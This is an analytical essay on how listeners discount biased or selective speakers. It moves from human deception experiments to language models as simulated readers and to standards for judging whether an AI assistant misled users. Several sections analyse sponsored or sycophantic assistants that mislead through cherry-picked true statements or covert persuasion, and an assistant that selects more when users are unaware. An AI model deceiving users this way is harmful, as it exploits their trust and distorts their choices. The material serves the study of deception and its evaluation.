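Deceivers' choices also show how vigilant they think other people are. In a preliminary study for *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying* (Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues, 2017), 96 psychology students imagined awkward situations and chose what they would say. In one, a man comes home from Las Vegas, where he won $2,000 at poker and lost $4,500 at other games. His wife, who believes he has got over his gambling problems, asks if he gambled. Across the situations, students chose the full truth 37% of the time, a misleading truth such as "I won $2000 playing Poker" another 37%, something uninformative 15% and an outright lie 10%.

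The researchers used the treasure game to vary how suspicious the listener was. Participants now played the pirate, and could reveal evidence that was helpful, uninformative or misleading. In the first experiment, 120 students learned how many of the six possible senders were deceivers, and that the listener knew this. The number had no detectable effect on what participants chose, even though a listener who faces five deceivers should be far more suspicious than one who faces one. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants whether the listener expected the evidence to come from a teammate or an opponent. The 76 people in the analysis chose misleading evidence much more often when the listener expected a teammate.

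Even with a trusting listener, participants usually preferred uninformative evidence. They seem to have underestimated how easy such a listener is to fool, since the listeners in Ransom's study were least accurate when they trusted the sender and received misleading evidence. Participants also had reason to be cautious, because some of the misleading evidence ruled out one or two of the false maps. The more maps it ruled out, the less often they chose it.

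Franke, Dulcinati and Pouscoulous (2019), in *Strategies of Deception*, studied verbal hints. Their 103 participants saw two cards, knew which one would win, and chose a description for a partner who had to pick a card. Suppose the winning card shows only keys, while the losing card shows keys and other things. "Some of the objects are keys" is true of both cards but suggests the losing one, because a helpful speaker would have said "all" to describe the winning card. In the cooperative version, participants wanted the partner to pick the winning card. In two competitive versions, they wanted the partner to pick the losing card, and the partner knew this.

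The partner was a computer program. In the practice rounds of one competitive version, it treated every description as true, so participants had to describe the losing card. In the other, it always did the opposite of what the description suggested, so they had to bluff by describing the winning card. Franke and colleagues based their conclusions on people who made the better choice in at least half of the practice rounds, which excluded about four in ten of those in the competitive versions. The rest used misleading hints like the one about keys, but on the whole less consistently than outright falsehoods, perhaps because the partner might miss the hint.

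These results concern speakers, and the participants had seen how the partner behaved. For listeners, Franke and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Dulcinati and by Pryslopska, in which people were less likely to accept what an uncooperative speaker implied. In Dulcinati's study, listeners treated both what the speaker stated and what he implied as false about half the time. This may be a sensible response to an opponent who could be bluffing, rather than a sign of confusion. If he is equally likely to describe either card, his description carries no information, and listeners can't do better than guessing.

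### Correcting for a speaker with a known bias

People do better when they know which way the speaker wants to mislead them. In a game from *Inferring truth from lies* (Oey and Vul, 2022), a sender draws 100 red and blue marbles, can click on marbles to change their colour, and then shows them to a judge, who estimates how many were originally red. The judge knows whether the sender wants the estimate to be too high or too low. For some of the 131 students in the analysis, each change took one click. For others, the first change took one click, the second took two and so on, so changing ten marbles took 55 clicks instead of 10.

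Participants alternated between the two roles. As senders, they changed about 7 marbles on average when lying took few clicks and between 2 and 3 when it took many. As judges, they corrected in the right direction, subtracting about 7 from reports by senders who wanted a high estimate and adding about 6 to reports by those who wanted a low one. They corrected by about 4 marbles more when lying took few clicks. Their opponent was in fact a program whose lies averaged 5 marbles however many clicks they took, and participants never saw the true number behind any report. They must therefore have brought their expectations about how senders lie to the game or learned them from playing the sender.

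Participants who told bigger lies as senders also made bigger corrections as judges. After allowing for the version of the game people played, the size of a person's own lies accounted for 32% of the differences in how much they corrected. If you know nothing else about other people, it is reasonable to start by assuming they lie about as much as you do. But this assumption protects the most honest listeners least, because they subtract too little from a habitual exaggerator's reports.

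In a related game from *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022), the listener decides whether to accuse the speaker of lying. The speaker draws 10 marbles from a box and reports how many are red. If the listener accepts the report, the speaker gets a point for each red marble reported and the listener gets a point for each of the rest. If the listener challenges a lie, the listener gains 5 points and the speaker loses 5. If the listener challenges a true report, the listener loses 5 points. Each player tries to win by as many points as possible.

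These payoffs determine how suspicious a receiver needs to be. After a report of 7, accepting leaves the receiver 4 points behind on that round. Exposing a lie puts the receiver 10 points ahead, and a false accusation leaves the receiver 9 behind. If p is the probability that the report is a lie, the receiver should challenge it when 10p − 9(1 − p) > −4, which means when p is above 0.26. For a report of k red marbles, the general rule is:

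Challenge if p > 5 / (5 + 2k)

The receiver should challenge a report of 10 if there is more than a 20% chance that it is a lie, but a report of 3 only if that chance is above 45%. Both players can see the mixture of marbles in the box, and the receiver can use it to estimate p. The table shows which reports the 212 students in the first experiment were most willing to accept.

| Red marbles in the box | Average honest draw | Most accepted report if the sender wants a high number | Most accepted report if the sender wants a low number |
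|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 5 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 80% | 8 | 4.6 | 7.1 |

The students accepted higher numbers when the box contained more red marbles, and were most willing to believe senders who reported against their own interest. But the table doesn't show whether the students were suspicious enough, because a receiver should challenge high reports more readily than low ones because of the payoffs alone, even if both are equally likely to be lies.

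In a second experiment, with 258 students, the receiver could see only some of the marbles through a window, while the sender could see them all and knew what the receiver saw. Senders fitted their lies more to the receiver's view, which explained about 12% of the variation in the lies, than to the true contents of the box, which explained 0.3%. Judging a claim by its plausibility therefore protects listeners less when the speaker knows what they already believe.

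### Silence, sales talk and disclosed conflicts

In the last section's hygiene certificate example, rational customers assume the worst about a missing certificate, which can force restaurants to reveal bad scores. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game of this kind in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* and found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence.

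The restaurant example shows why this leniency lasts. Suppose customers assume that restaurants without a certificate scored 2.2 on average. Owners with a score of 1 or 2 will then hide their certificates, and those with 3 or more will display theirs. The hidden scores actually average 1.5, so customers overrate these restaurants by 0.7 points. Owners who scored 2 gain by hiding their certificates, but they would display them if customers assumed an average below 2.

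Jin and colleagues also asked players what they expected. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and senders who expected receivers to be more lenient withheld more. Receivers acted in line with their own beliefs, but those beliefs were too generous to senders. This makes them misspecified listeners, because they act on a mistaken assumption about the speaker. The effect of feedback suggests that people can correct this assumption if they repeatedly find out what senders withheld, which customers in ordinary life often don't.

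Experiments on cheap talk make receivers' trust look more reasonable. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's model in the laboratory. Senders revealed more of the truth, and receivers relied more on their messages, than the model predicts in equilibrium. Economists call this reliance overtrust, but how much trust is too much depends on how speakers actually behave. A receiver who treated these senders as fully strategic would have ignored useful information.

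Professional persuaders may be less scrupulous. In *Are Small Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) examined trading on the New York Stock Exchange after analysts published recommendations, which tend to be too favourable. Large traders bought after "strong buy", did nothing after "buy" and sold after "hold", as if they had moved every recommendation down a step. Small traders took the recommendations at face value, buying after both "strong buy" and "buy" and doing nothing after "hold". This is the division between sophisticated and naive investors that Kartik and colleagues assume. But Malmendier and Shanthikumar inferred beliefs from trades, and small investors may find it too much work to learn how each analyst is biased.

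Disclosing an adviser's bias can make listeners' estimates less accurate. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), participants estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and participants did not discount their advice enough to make up for it. For example, if disclosure makes an adviser add another £4 to his figure and the listener subtract another £2, her estimate ends up £2 further from the truth than without the disclosure.

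This result can be reconciled with the vignette experiments on commissions, in which people discounted advice according to the adviser's incentives, because participants had a harder task in the coin experiment. The advisers in the vignettes always said the same thing, so participants only had to recognise that a commission is a reason for doubt. In the coin experiment, they also had to know how much the adviser had exaggerated and anticipate that the disclosure itself would change his advice.

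### Trust by default, or vigilant enough?

According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's *Truth-Default Theory* (2014), listeners normally assume honesty without considering whether they are being deceived, until something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction or a warning from someone else. In typical lie-detection studies, participants watch video clips and try to tell the lies from the truths. Oey and colleagues report that average accuracy in these studies is about 54%.

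If half of the statements in a lie-detection test are lies, someone who believes everything will be right 50% of the time, almost as often as people who try to catch the liars. Levine thinks believing people by default works much better in ordinary life, where most statements are honest. But the few lies go undetected, and some of them may do serious harm.

Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than this suggests. He says they compare a claim with what they already believe, and consider the arguments for it and who is making it. If they find no reason to accept a surprising claim, they tend to reject it. He points out that most propaganda and advertising changes few minds.

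Levine's and Mercier's theories can each explain some of the experiments better than the other. Levine's theory fits the learners who had only the clues to go on and hardly ever recognised a misleading informant. It also fits the listeners in the treasure game, who changed their interpretation as soon as they heard that the sender was an opponent. Mercier's theory fits the receivers in the marble game, who became more doubtful as a report became less plausible or more profitable for the sender. But these receivers were openly competing from the start, so Levine could reply that the rules of the game had already triggered their suspicion.

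A selective speaker is a problem for both theories. True statements don't contradict anything the listener knows, and a favourable review of an ordinary product is plausible, so suspicion is unlikely. Neither theory explains much about the participants who knew that Ellie was unhelpful and still couldn't use her clues. They were suspicious, with good reason, but had no workable idea of what an unhelpful person would say. The debate over gullibility is about when people become suspicious, but the coin and rectangle experiments show that suspicious listeners can still correct by the wrong amount.

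### Listening to an AI

People who use chatbots may know that the software can flatter them or serve somebody else's interests, but not whether it is doing so now. The users whose delusions Chandra and colleagues discuss came to suspect flattery, but their delusions kept getting worse, so people who are suspicious do not always discount what a chatbot says enough. Batista and Griffiths's number-sequence experiment shows only what happens to people who have had no warning.

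Comparing covert with open persuasion would not isolate the effect of vigilance. Suppose one group of users talks for several weeks to a chatbot that slips in arguments against an economic policy whenever the topic comes up. Another group has a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argues against the policy, and the open argument changes opinions far more.

A simple theory of vigilance would predict the opposite, because users can discount a speaker only if they know or suspect that it is trying to persuade them. But the covert chatbot has to wait for an opportunity, while the open one can devote the whole conversation to making its case. The difference in results may therefore reflect how much argument people heard and how closely they attended to it. People may still have discounted what the open chatbot said, and the same conversation might have moved them even further if they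 had thought the chatbot was impartial.

A small effect from covert slant would be equally ambiguous. Users may have noticed the slant and resisted it, which would be vigilance, or they may have barely noticed the arguments, which would not.

People could also change their opinions a lot after talking to the open chatbot without having been fooled. If a chatbot points out that a policy's cost estimate counts the same expense twice, and the user checks the sum and agrees, the user shouldn't ignore the mistake because of the chatbot's motive. The motive matters more for claims the user cannot check and for what the chatbot leaves out. An experiment on political opinions also has no correct answer to compare people's opinions with, so even if it measures how much people discount the chatbot's claims, that discount could be too small or too large.

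A cleaner test would show everyone the same messages and vary only what they know about the speaker's aim, using a question with a known answer. For a sponsored assistant, researchers could use the two-review example, telling half of the users that the assistant picks a review at random and the other half that the seller pays it to report a favourable one whenever it can. After a favourable report, a rational user's belief should be 0.60 in the first group and 0.568 in the second. After an unfavourable report, it should be 0.40 and 0.308. Knowing about the sponsorship should thus lower the user's belief by only about 3 percentage points after a favourable report, but by about 9 after an unfavourable one. A study that looked only at favourable reports could therefore miss much of users' vigilance.

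## Language models as listeners

Measuring what a text makes people believe requires new participants for each version of the text. Researchers who want to score thousands of conversations sometimes use a language model as the reader instead, and record the beliefs it reports after reading. The score then depends on how much the model trusts the speaker as well as on what the speaker wrote. Ordinary sales talk will look deceptive if the model is too trusting, and real deception will look harmless if it is too suspicious.

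### How a simulated reader works

The researcher asks the model for its prior, shows it the text, and then asks for its posterior. If the researcher knows the truth, the two answers show whether the text moved the model towards or away from it.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of this kind called belief misalignment. In one setting, one language model plays a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house, and another plays the buyer. After each of the seller's messages, a model reports what the buyer now believes about features such as the garage. The score is the gap between those beliefs and the facts.

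This buyer is credulous by design. Its prompt does not tell it to suspect deception, and the mathematical model of the buyer assumes that anything the seller states about a feature is true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the house has a garage, and the seller falsely says that it has one. If ε is 0.05, the buyer's belief in the garage rises to 0.95, and because there is no garage, the error is also 0.95. A buyer who expected sellers to invent a garage for half of the houses without one would only reach 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67, so the error from the same lie would be almost a third lower.

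Belief misalignment matched human judgments of deception more closely than the other measures Abdulhai and colleagues tried. This is a good reason to use it to find statements that people would call deceptive, but it doesn't show that human buyers would have formed the same beliefs as the model reader. The researchers also used the measure to train models to deceive less. The choice of reader matters even more in training, because a lie changes a suspicious reader's beliefs less and so receives a smaller penalty.

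The wording of the prompt can also introduce assumptions about the speaker. "Read this sponsor message" and "read this information" suggest different motives. If the prompt does not describe the speaker, the model's answer depends on the level of trust it acquired in training.

A researcher can look for such an assumption by also questioning the model as a speaker. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) does this and checks whether each model's answers as a listener follow from its answers as a speaker. If a model would never make a statement in some state of the world, it should rule out that state when it hears the statement, whatever its prior. In the two-review example, a researcher could ask the model how often a selective assistant would report a favourable review if the product were good, and how often if it were bad. A model that correctly answers 84% and 64% but still gives a posterior of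 0.60 is not using its own description of the assistant.

The comparison also needs a control text. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that the stated beliefs of Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted after reading even when the researchers masked the information relevant to the topic. Some of the change between prior and posterior may therefore be unrelated to the speaker's claims.

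### Vignettes and real advertisements

Wu and colleagues gave ten language models the scenarios that Oktar and colleagues had used with people, in which advisers recommend a credit card, a house or a drug. The language models rated each offer from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, they rated how much each adviser cared about the listener and how much the payment would matter to the adviser. Wu and colleagues put these ratings of the advisers into Oktar and colleagues' Bayesian model and compared its predictions with the language models' ratings of the offers. The table shows eight of the ten language models.

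| Language model | Correlation with the Bayesian model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| o1 | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.326 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.288 | 0.266 |

The top four discounted advice much as people do. The three reasoning models, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were less consistent, especially when the prompt asked them to help a user decide rather than decide for themselves. A small change in wording can greatly change how a model simulates a reader. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the Bayesian model was 0.793 when the prompt began "You are interested in getting a credit card", or the equivalent for houses and medicine, but −0.141 when "you" became "I".

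These correlations show whether a model's ratings rise and fall where they should, but not whether the ratings are too high or too low overall. A model that rated every offer 20 points higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with them. The Bayesian comparison also uses the model's own assessments of the advisers, so a model that greatly overestimated how good strangers' motives are could still score well on it.

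Wu and colleagues then used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the product, the channel's concern for its viewers and the value of the sponsorship to the channel. The correlations with the Bayesian model now ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. In 10 of 12 comparisons, they were higher for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for the longest quarter. In the other two, both correlations were close to zero. This suggests that the details of a long sales pitch distract the models from the speaker's motive.

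The correlations may be low for reasons other than credulity. All the speakers were paid promoters, so their incentives probably varied less than those of advisers who earn anything from $0 to $1,000. The pitches also described different products. That is a legitimate reason to rate some pitches higher than others, but the Bayesian model leaves it out. Wu and colleagues report no human ratings of these advertisements, so people might not have matched the Bayesian model any better. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study, so its exact figures are out of date.

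*Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, July 2026) tested prompts that tell a model to reason about a language teacher's aims and incentives. It reports a correlation with a Bayesian model of 0.937 in structured scenarios, and of 0.287 to 0.345 on real teaching material. But its baseline results for ten models in the structured scenarios are identical to those of Wu and colleagues, and so are its baselines for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real material. Experiments on translation lessons and on credit cards are very unlikely to give the same figures to three decimal places. The baselines are therefore not independent evidence about the models, and the reported benefit of the new prompts is unreliable.

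### Recognising bad advice and still following it

The October 2026 revision of *Under the Influence* covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Robinson and colleagues gave six models three kinds of task: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, picking the best deal from listings that included a scam, and choosing the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 played an adviser who was either helpful or malicious. Without advice, each model succeeded in about 70% of tasks on average. Malicious advice lowered the success rate by an average of 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9.

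The researchers also asked the models to rate the recommended actions from −1 (directly against the goal) to 1 (the best possible). Malicious advice averaged −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. The models could tell good advice from bad when asked, but often followed the bad advice anyway. There were only 24 tasks, but the result matters for anyone designing a simulated reader, because a model may seem vigilant when asked whether a recommendation is sound and credulous when asked which product to buy.

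Language models can be misled by selected facts as well as by bad advice. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested usually accepted unsupported claims after reading posts that were all true but selectively chosen.

### What prompting changes

Wu and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to consider why the channel was recommending the product and pay attention to the channel's intentions and incentives. This significantly raised the correlation with the Bayesian model in 8 of 12 conditions, but the highest correlation was still only 0.31. Robinson and colleagues warned their agents that the advice could be helpful or manipulative. The warning raised success by 18.1 points when the adviser was malicious, but lowered it by 15.6 points when the adviser was helpful.

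They also built a "vigilance harness" that questions the model in three separate conversations. In the first, the model identifies the action the adviser recommends. In the second, it rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and in the third, it chooses an action without any advice. A Bayesian rule uses the rating to update a trust score that starts at 0.5. If the adviser and the agent disagree, the agent follows the adviser only if this score is higher than the agent's estimated success rate without advice.

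The harness recovered 36.4 of the 40.6 points lost to malicious advice, but gave up 17.2 of the 19.9 gained from helpful advice. Agents using it therefore scored about 4 points below their unadvised success rate with a malicious adviser and 3 points above it with a helpful one. The adviser lost most of its influence because the rule makes it hard for advice to overrule an agent's choice. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time on its own, a first piece of advice can do so only if the model rates the recommended action above about 0.89 out of 1.

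A prompt that makes a model less likely to accept false claims may simply make it less likely to accept any claim. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) separate these effects in *Correction or Manipulation?* by having simulated users challenge a model's answers, sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly. Suppose a model gives in to 80% of correct challenges and 60% of incorrect ones, and a warning reduces these figures to 40% and 20%. The model makes fewer false concessions, but it is no better at telling correct challenges from incorrect ones. The standard measure of discrimination, which converts each percentage to a position on a bell curve and takes the difference, is 0.59 with or without the warning.

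Basta and colleagues tested instructing models to change an answer only if re-examination or checkable evidence supported the change. The instruction mainly affected how readily models gave in, and it improved discrimination in only one of the seven models. Only the GPT-6 models discriminated well. But the speaker in these tests was the user, and models may respond differently to a text by someone else.

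Some suspicion can even be worse than none, according to *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (Madhyastha, 2026), which its author calls work in progress. The paper extends RSA to readers who reason to different depths. The shallowest considers only the claim, the middle one also considers who is said to have made it, and the deepest also considers why that person would say it. On 427 political statements that attributed a claim to somebody, their average errors were 0.450, 0.510 and 0.340, respectively. The middle reader did worst, slightly worse than if it had answered 0.5 every time, because it treated the attribution as support for the claim without considering the motive.

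Madhyastha measured these errors against fact-checkers' verdicts, not against what human readers believed, so the errors don't show which reader is most like a person. The test of a version that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro covered only 50 claims. But Madhyastha also ran nine types of reader on each claim and recorded how much they disagreed. This would help in judging whether a text is misleading, because a single average would hide cases where the verdict depends on the choice of reader.

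### One recommendation, two verdicts

Suppose a manufacturer pays an AI assistant to recommend its headphones. The assistant truthfully tells a user, "I recommend these. Reviewers praise the comfortable fit." The headphones are bad, and a researcher wants to know whether this message would mislead a reader who initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the headphones being good.

Reviewers praise the sound of 80% of good headphones and 20% of bad ones. They praise the fit of 60% of good ones and 40% of bad ones, regardless of whether they praise the sound. Two simulated readers receive these figures with different descriptions of the assistant. In the credulous reader's prompt, the assistant picks sound or fit at random and reports what reviewers thought of it. In the suspicious reader's prompt, the assistant mentions praise for the sound whenever there is any, and mentions praise for the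 fit only when there is none for the sound.

| Simulated reader | Would hear praise for the fit if good | Would hear it if bad | Belief that the headphones are good | Verdict on the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.60 | Misleading |
| Suspicious | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.27 | Informative |

The message moves the credulous reader away from the truth and the suspicious reader towards it. If the headphones were good, it would do the opposite. Both readers apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same words, and they reach different conclusions only because their prompts describe the assistant differently.

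A reader who was unsure how the assistant chose would fall somewhere in between. The verdict changes from "misleading" to "informative" once the reader assigns a probability of one in three to the assistant choosing in the suspicious way. A simulated reader that is slightly too charitable could therefore produce the verdict "misleading" when a better-calibrated one would produce "informative".

### What to calibrate against

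Some evidence suggests that current models are too charitable. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked models why a doctor had reported a colleague for fraudulent billing, and compared their answers with people's. Four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rated the doctor as less self-interested than people did, by 0.10 to 1.46 points on a six-point scale. They also judged the doctor less intent on harming the colleague.

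In a similar scenario with open-ended answers, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues as a motive, while at most 1% of Gemma 4 12B's answers did. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, 55% to 93% of the model's answers mentioned such a motive. A simulated reader may miss a motive that people would suspect, unless the text or the prompt supplies a reason for it. This result may not apply to sellers, because models may recognize a commission as a motive more easily than a whistleblower's wish to harm colleagues.

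To predict what people will believe, researchers need to show the same texts to people from the intended audience and record their beliefs before and after reading. The simulated reader should match the size of the changes in belief, how much people differ, and how they rank the texts. The comparison should include long, realistic texts, because the models that Wu and colleagues tested did well on short scenarios but badly on advertisements. Researchers also need to repeat the comparison when they change the model or the prompt.

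To compare the reader with a rational listener, we need texts from speakers whose rule for choosing what to say is known. The two-review example would work, because Bayes' rule gives the correct posterior for each kind of assistant. If the reader gives lower answers for the selective assistant, but by the wrong amounts, it responds to the motive but miscalculates its effect on what the assistant reports.

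## Which listener to use in judging whether an AI assistant misled

Before building a simulated reader that copies ordinary users or one that reasons perfectly about the assistant, a researcher has to decide whose beliefs should determine whether the assistant misled anyone. The candidates include a credulous listener, a vigilant listener who knows how the assistant chooses what to say, the person who was using it, the listener the assistant expects, and a whole population of users. The choice can change the conclusion even when the assistant never says anything false.

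### Same reports, opposite verdicts

Suppose an assistant in the two-review example counts as misleading if its reports move the listener's belief away from the truth on average. The listener starts at 0.5, so the assistant is misleading if the average belief after the reports is above 0.5 when the product is bad, or below 0.5 when it is good.

| Average belief that the product is good | Selective assistant, bad product | Selective assistant, good product | Impartial assistant, bad product | Impartial assistant, good product |
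|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous listener | 0.528 | 0.568 | 0.480 | 0.520 |
| Listener who knows the true policy | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0.480 | 0.520 |
| Listener who always expects selection | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0.412 | 0.464 |

The selective assistant counts as misleading about bad products if we judge it by a credulous listener, but not if we judge it by a listener who knows its policy. A listener who expects every assistant to be selective isn't misled by it either, but this standard makes the impartial assistant count as misleading, because its reports about a good product lower the listener's average belief that the product is good to 0.464. The impartial assistant did nothing wrong, since it picked a review at random and quoted it accurately.

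The table uses averages because a single report is weak evidence of whether the assistant misled. An impartial assistant will pick a favourable review of a bad product 40% of the time, and all three listeners' beliefs then move away from the truth. Anyone judging one message at a time would blame the assistant for bad luck.

### The credulous yardstick

A user usually can't find out how an assistant selects what to say, though its developer can. That is a good reason to judge the assistant by a credulous listener, who makes no allowance for selection. This listener also trusts the assistant whatever its reputation, so the assistant can't improve its score by becoming less trusted.

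But judging an assistant by what a credulous listener would believe penalises exaggeration that everybody discounts. Suppose every shopping site adds one star to its ratings and every shopper subtracts one. If an assistant gives a three-star product four stars, shoppers correctly conclude that it deserves three, while a credulous listener's estimate is one star too high. Giving the product three stars would make the credulous listener's estimate correct, but real shoppers would think it deserves two. A developer who trained an assistant to do well on this measure would be teaching it to mislead people.

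A defender of the credulous listener could reply that the listener should be naive about the speaker's motives but still know what words currently mean. If "four stars" has come to mean three, the listener can interpret it as three. This works as long as nearly everyone makes the same adjustment and the adjustment is accurate. If a tenth of shoppers are new to the site and take four stars at face value, no single meaning is right for everybody, and the evaluator has to find out how many people interpret the rating each way.

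### A yardstick that acquits everyone

A listener who knows the assistant's true policy seems a fairer judge, because any mistakes she still makes come from bad luck and not from misunderstanding that policy. In *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, Eilat and Neeman (2023) defend the related view that a speaker deceives only by departing from the policy its listener expects, in a way that distorts the listener's beliefs. If Alice tells Bob as she leaves the dentist's office that she has just had the best time of her life, she is lying, but he knows it isn't true, so she hasn't deceived him.

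However, no assistant can fail this test if the baseline is the listener's starting belief. When a listener's model of the speaker is correct, her belief in the true state never falls on average. Even an assistant that invents a favourable review for every product would pass, because a listener who knows it does this ignores the review and stays at 0.5.

The evaluator could instead compare the listener's belief with what it would have been if the assistant had quoted both reviews. For a bad product, that belief averages 0.462. The listener's belief is 0.474 with the selective assistant and 0.480 with the impartial one, a difference of 0.012 and 0.018 respectively, so the impartial assistant scores worse even though it is honest. This comparison measures how much an assistant left unsaid, which matters to users but is different from whether it misled them.

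Eilat and Neeman compare the listener's belief with the one that the expected policy should have produced. An assistant fails this test if users expect impartial reports and it quietly starts selecting what to report. Once users find out, the same conduct passes, so an assistant can defend itself by showing that its selectivity is well known. But users still don't get the information they used to get. Honest competitors suffer too, because people who have learned to expect selection everywhere will underrate the good products that an impartial assistant describes.

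A heavier penalty can even make the outcome worse, as a variation on one of Eilat and Neeman's examples shows. Suppose a third of products are good, the seller's assistant knows which, and the user buys if a product is at least 50% likely to be good. The assistant gains 1 from each sale, minus a penalty equal to the gap between the belief it causes and the belief that its expected message would have caused.

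If users expect honest reports, the assistant gains 1 by calling a bad product good but also incurs a penalty of 1, because it raises the user's belief that the product is good from 0 to 1. It therefore has no reason to lie. Now suppose users expect it to say "good" about every good product and half of the bad ones. When they hear "good", they then believe the product is good with probability 0.5, which is just enough for a sale. Calling one of the other bad products good would gain the assistant 1 and incur a penalty of only 0.5, so it would break this policy, and users could not go on expecting it.

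If the penalty doubles, the assistant no longer gains by breaking the second policy. It also prefers that policy to honesty, because it sells two-thirds of the products instead of one-third. Users are now right only two times in three, whereas under the honest policy they were always right. A penalty for surprising users holds the assistant to whatever policy they have come to expect, even one that keeps them badly informed.

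### The actual user

An assistant misleads a particular person, which suggests asking what that person came to believe. This is especially important for assistants that adapt to their users. A sycophantic chatbot gives each user evidence for whatever she already suspects. A test listener with no opinion might find it balanced, even though it pushes two users with opposite opinions further apart.

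A user's mistake does not always show that the assistant misled him, because people can misunderstand good answers. A user who reads that a medicine "rarely causes drowsiness" may skim and conclude that it is a sleeping pill. Another may distrust an impartial assistant because a different one cheated him, and end up believing with probability 0.464 that a good product is good.

It helps to judge a message as Sobel does, by comparing it with the speaker's other options. If a user would have misread any wording, the assistant could not have done better. But the assistant could have helped the suspicious user, even though it didn't cause his suspicion, because quoting both reviews would have brought his average belief about a good product to 0.538.

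Developers cannot question every user before and after every answer, so they have to test a sample and assume that other users would react similarly.

### The listener the assistant expects

Sobel judges deception by the speaker's own model of the listener. By this standard, an assistant that cherry-picks because it expects the user to trust it has tried to deceive her, even if she turns out to be suspicious. An assistant that makes an obvious joke isn't at fault if one user takes the joke seriously.

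This standard can excuse an assistant for being wrong about its users. If the assistant assumes everyone knows that the seller pays it, it can go on misleading people who don't know. An assistant may also have no stable expectation about its listener, and if asked for one, it may just give a convenient answer.

An evaluator can instead test the assistant's behavior by telling it in some conversations that the user knows about the sponsorship and in others that the user doesn't, while keeping the reviews and the question the same. If the assistant chooses reviews more selectively when the user is unaware, it is taking advantage of that ignorance. The students who played deceivers in the treasure game showed the same pattern, choosing misleading evidence more often when the listener expected a teammate. Finding this pattern would be good evidence against the assistant, but not finding it wouldn't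 clear the assistant, because it may be equally selective with everyone.

### A population of users

Since users differ, an evaluator could estimate how many of them are credulous, vigilant or needlessly suspicious, and judge the assistant by its effect on this mixture. The evaluator can then use the evidence on how people discount what they are told, without assuming one typical user.

Averaging beliefs over the mixture can hide the people the assistant misleads. Suppose some users are credulous, the rest know the policy, and the selective assistant describes a bad product. The average belief rises above 0.5 only if more than about 48% of users are credulous. If 45% are credulous, the average is 0.498, so the assistant passes even though it misleads nearly half its users. The analyst who exaggerated to a mostly sophisticated market was an extreme case because his few naive listeners lost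 more as their share of the market shrank.

The evaluator can avoid this by reporting how many people the assistant misled and by how much, instead of letting one person's gain cancel another's loss. The evaluator must still decide how many misled people are too many and whether it matters who they are. Consumer law has had to make the same decision for advertisers.

### The consumer acting reasonably

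US courts once read the law as protecting even "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous" (quoted in the textbook chapter *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, later chose a less trusting listener. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) said it would judge what companies say, leave out and do by the likely effect on a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances". The deception must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses. Two commissioners dissented.

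The FTC does not hold companies responsible for every misunderstanding. It quotes a 1963 decision about people who think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark and may therefore misunderstand an honest label on a pastry made in America. But if an advertisement conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if some customers understood the advertisement correctly.

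The standard changes with the audience. When a company sells a supposed cure to terminally ill people, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would react, because they may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims. It judges prescription drug ads aimed at doctors by what doctors know. By the same reasoning, we would assume a more trusting listener when judging a homework assistant for children than when judging a research tool for financial analysts.

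The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 takes a similar approach. Its usual standard is the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The standard changes if a trader could reasonably foresee that a practice would distort the choices only of an identifiable group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. Authorities then judge the practice by the average member of that group. The directive also says the average-consumer test is not a statistical one, so courts may use their own judgment about how such a person would typically react.

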